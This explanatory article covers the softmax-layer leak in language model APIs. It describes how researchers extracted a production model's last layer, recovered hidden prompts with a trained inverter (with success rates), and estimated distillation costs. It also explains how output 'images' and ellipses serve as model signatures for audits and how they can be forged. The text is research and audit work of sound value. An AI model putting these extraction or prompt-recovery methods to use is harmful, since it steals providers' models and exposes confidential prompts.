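The two teams that found the leak disagree about whether it is a threat or a useful feature. Carlini and colleagues treat exploiting it as theft. They saw no immediate practical consequence of losing one layer, but their attack was the first to extract exact parameters from a production language model, and they worried that extensions of it might recover more. Finlayson and colleagues call the leak a feature that providers may want to keep, because customers can use it to check which model they are getting and whether it has changed. They think this benefit outweighs the harm to providers.

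### What can a thief do with the last layer?

The last layer is of little use on its own, because a thief who has it still lacks the layers that compute hidden vectors from text. In a model with 7 billion parameters, a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000, the last layer holds about 6% of the parameters. Finlayson and colleagues add that knowing the width doesn't help a competitor improve its own model, though it might help the competitor guess what the provider's model costs to run.

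The stolen copy isn't exact either. In the toy model, swapping the two columns of W and the two numbers in every hidden vector leaves all the logits unchanged, so nobody can tell from the outputs which column comes first. More generally, a thief can't distinguish W from a version with its columns mixed together if the hidden vectors are mixed in the opposite way. Carlini and colleagues' practical method leaves all d² numbers of this mixture unknown, or about 17 million for a width of 4,096. They suggested that rounding might reveal the mixture. Large production models often store each weight in only 4 or 8 bits, and only the right mixture would give every weight one of the few values those bits allow. Finding it is an NP-hard problem, so no known method solves every case quickly, but some cases may be easier.

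The layers beneath the last one are much harder to reach. They are nonlinear, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to them. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* argues that a better technique wouldn't be enough, because layers with different widths or parameters can produce exactly the same outputs. In one of its toy models, adding two neurons that cancel each other out widens a layer from 32 to 34 neurons without changing any output. The toy model's inputs also vary in only 8 of its 64 dimensions. This means 1,792 of the 2,048 parameters in one matrix could take other values without affecting any output, so an attacker couldn't infer them.

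This is less reassuring for providers than it looks. The hidden share, 87.5%, is the share of dimensions that the toy model's inputs don't use, and a real model may use nearly all of its dimensions. A thief also doesn't need parameters that never affect an output, since any layer that produces the same outputs would do. The paper leaves open whether a general proof of impossibility exists for realistic models.

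Later researchers have extracted other details rather than deeper layers. Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, estimated the widths of 32 open models to within 23% on average without using logit bias, at 12 to 190 times the earlier cost. Zhang and colleagues identified the number format by searching for a constant that, when added to all 20 logprobs, would bring them back to values that a given format can represent. The format is a minor secret, but customers could use this method to detect when a provider switches to cheaper, less precise arithmetic.

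### Cheaper copying and prompt recovery

Full outputs are a more practical concern. In distillation, a developer trains one model to imitate another, and complete lists of probabilities carry more information than text alone. At the USC team's price of $5 per million calls, with four new tokens per call, a million full outputs would cost $125,000. A customer who already had the model's image, the space in which all its outputs lie, would pay only about $5,000. Finlayson and colleagues argue that distillation was already a known threat and that their method only makes it more efficient. That is true, but a 96% price cut could decide whether someone attempts it. Neither team trained a copy this way, so it is unclear how much better such a copy would be than one trained on text.

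There is experimental evidence that the leak can help attackers recover a service's hidden prompt. Morris and colleagues had inferred hidden prompts from the full set of logprobs for a single token of the reply. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) replaced the full set with slightly more than d logprobs, or about 4,600 instead of 100,277 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. An attacker could therefore read 21 successive tokens of a reply with fewer logprobs than the older method needed for one. The extra tokens help because some parts of a prompt affect only the later tokens.

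The researchers trained a second model, called an inverter, to reconstruct prompts from these compressed outputs. They counted how often it recovered the whole prompt exactly:

| Target model | Type of prompt | Best earlier method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | Similar to the training prompts | 23% | 51% |
| Llama 2 Chat | Coding tasks | 17% | 60% |
| Llama 2 Chat | Conversations from Anthropic's safety data | 7% | 13% |
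| Llama 3 Instruct | Similar to the training prompts | – | 33% |
| Llama 3 Instruct | Coding tasks | – | 22% |
| Llama 3 Instruct | Conversations from Anthropic's safety data | – | 5% |

The inverter read fewer tokens in the Llama 3 tests, but that explains only part of the difference. Limited to the same number of tokens, it still recovered 57% of the coding prompts from Llama 2 Chat. Nazir and colleagues suspect that Llama 3's more thorough safety training makes its prompts harder to recover.

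The researchers did not test the method on OpenAI's models. Their training data came from 2 million prompts with 16 tokens of output each, and collecting the same data from gpt-3.5-turbo would have cost more than $180,000 at the USC team's price. However, they propose a way to adapt a trained inverter to a new model without further training. An attacker would also need the logprobs that the model produced under the hidden prompt, which an application that shows only text doesn't reveal.

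### How the image identifies a model

The leak could be a tool for customers because the image can serve as a model's signature. In every output of the toy model, the third and fourth logprobs add up to twice the first. A new hidden prompt changes the hidden vector but not this relation. Changing the third row of W from (1, 1) to (1, 1.1) breaks the relation for almost every prompt. Pythia-70m, with a width of 512 and a vocabulary of 50,304, has almost 50,000 such relations. An auditor can check them without knowing the prompt, and another model's output is extremely unlikely to satisfy them all.

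Finlayson and colleagues tested whether an output could be traced to the model version that produced it, using checkpoints of Pythia-70m, which are copies of the model saved during training. They took one output from the checkpoint at step 120,000 and tried to write it as a combination of outputs from each of several checkpoints in turn. Only the checkpoint that had produced the output gave a close fit, and even the ones just before and after it did not.

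They then drew up a guide to what customers could infer about an update:

| What the customer observes | Interpretation | Evidence in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Same logits, same image | No update | No separate test |
| Different logits, same image | New hidden prompt or partial fine-tune | Follows from the mathematics, but not tested |
| Image changes in only a few directions | LoRA update | Proposed, without a working algorithm |
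| Image changes | Full fine-tune | Supported by the Pythia test |

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) fine-tunes a model by adding the product of two thin matrices to an existing weight matrix. If a provider applied it to the softmax matrix, the old and new matrices would differ in only a few directions. But developers can apply LoRA to the attention layers alone, as Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) did in their experiments for *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. That leaves the softmax matrix and its image unchanged, so a customer using the guide could mistake a LoRA update for a new hidden prompt.

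A customer who already had the image could have cheaply monitored it for changes. Each check needs only one new output with slightly more than d logprobs. For a width d of 4,096, that takes about 1,000 calls and costs about half a cent. The USC team did not try this on a commercial model over time.

The image could also expose a company that sells access to an open model whose licence forbids commercial use. A match would be strong evidence of copying, even if the company used a hidden prompt to disguise the model. But the company could change the image by fine-tuning the model slightly, so a mismatch would prove nothing. In the Pythia test, the training between two neighbouring checkpoints was enough to change the image.

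A lecture by Finlayson (2026), *Accountability and Forensics in the Era of Closed Language Models*, describes a case where customers wanted this kind of check. In September 2024, a developer announced Reflection 70B as the world's top open-source model. Three days later, a user alleged that the API offered under that name was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with an added prompt and a filter that removed the word "claude". The image test couldn't have confirmed or ruled this out, because it needs full outputs from both services and Anthropic had never offered logit bias.

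### A signature that is harder to forge

Anyone who has a model's image can also fake its signature. Adding genuine outputs together in new proportions gives new outputs that satisfy every relation, so a forger could make it look as if a provider's model had produced something it never did. Finlayson and colleagues propose a stricter test in their later paper on signatures.

Nearly all current language models normalise the hidden vector to a fixed length just before the last layer, so the possible hidden vectors lie on the surface of a sphere. The last layer stretches and rotates this sphere into a high-dimensional ellipse, so genuine outputs lie on the surface of that ellipse and not just anywhere in the image. In the toy model, the hidden vectors (1, 2) and (2, -1) both have length √5, but their sum, (3, 1), has length √10. If the model normalised every hidden vector to length √5, a forger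 could still add the top and bottom rows of the table to get the middle row, which would pass the image test but fail the ellipse test.

The researchers tried this on open models with between 7 and 20 billion parameters. They first adjusted each model's outputs to fit the other models' images, in effect forging the simpler signature. The true source still stood out by several orders of magnitude, even when compared with the previous checkpoint of the same model.

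Every known method of forging the ellipse signature requires working out the ellipse first. For a model of width d, this takes about d(d + 3)/2 outputs, or 8.4 million when d is 4,096, whereas finding the image takes only 4,096. The researchers estimated that the queries would cost $1,056 for babbage-002 and $150,699 for gpt-3.5-turbo at OpenAI's September 2025 prices. The second figure assumes a width of 4,650, the upper limit. The cost grows roughly with the cube of the width, so a width of 4,096 would reduce it to about $103,000.

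A well-funded forger could afford that, but the computation is a bigger obstacle. The time to fit the ellipse grows with the sixth power of the model's width, so doubling the width multiplies the time by 64. The researchers estimated four years for babbage-002 on 64 processors and more than 16,000 years for Llama 3 70B. They warned that these are rough extrapolations, since they had timed the fitting only up to a width of 256, and they could not rule out a faster method. The model whose ellipse they recovered and checked in detail had just 1 million parameters and a width of 64.

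The researchers suggest that the law could require providers to share their ellipses with a trusted third party. If a user sued over a harmful output and the provider denied producing it, the third party could check whether the output lay on the ellipse. The third party would have to be trustworthy, because anyone who knows the ellipse can forge outputs. A dishonest user could also save genuine outputs from different conversations and splice them into a reply that the model never gave. They propose catching this with an inverter like the one Nazir and colleagues trained, which could show that the later outputs don't fit the earlier part of the reply.

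More basically, the user would need the logprobs, and someone harmed by a chatbot would usually have only the text. Providers can also easily remove the signature by altering the model or its outputs. The noise that Boyle and colleagues recommend for hiding a model's width would remove it, so a provider that added this noise would block audits as well as theft.

### What customers can check without the image

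Since OpenAI blocked the cheap way of collecting full outputs, the most practical audits have used the few logprobs that providers still return. Chauvin and colleagues send a model the single letter "x" and request one token in reply. The logprobs vary between requests, so the researchers average them over many requests and compare the result with earlier averages. In tests on open models, this method could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. LoRA updates were harder to detect because they change the parameters much less. Checking a model every hour would cost 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices.

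The researchers monitored 189 model endpoints from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. None were among the 19 OpenAI endpoints, and 34 involved open models, which customers might expect to stay the same. The researchers had asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, but xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details. The method can't tell a new model from new hardware or software, so it gives less information than the image would. It also works only on endpoints that return logprobs. On OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, 23% of the endpoints that responded returned them.

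*From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 120 studies on the security of commercial model services and lists the USC paper among the attacks on providers. In those studies, it found only one way for customers to check, without the provider's help, whether they are being served the wrong model. This method compares an API's replies with those of the original model, and in mid-2024 it found differences at 11 of 31 endpoints serving Meta's Llama models. Customers of a closed model have no original to compare with, so they can only look for changes over time. Unless the provider publishes the model's image, customers can likewise use the image only to detect changes, not to check whether they were given the promised model to begin with.

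Finlayson's lecture included a class debate on AI regulation, and one suggested proposal was a law requiring providers to disclose logprobs so that outsiders could audit them. Such a law would help customers detect changes to a model, but would also help anyone trying to distil the model or recover its hidden prompts.
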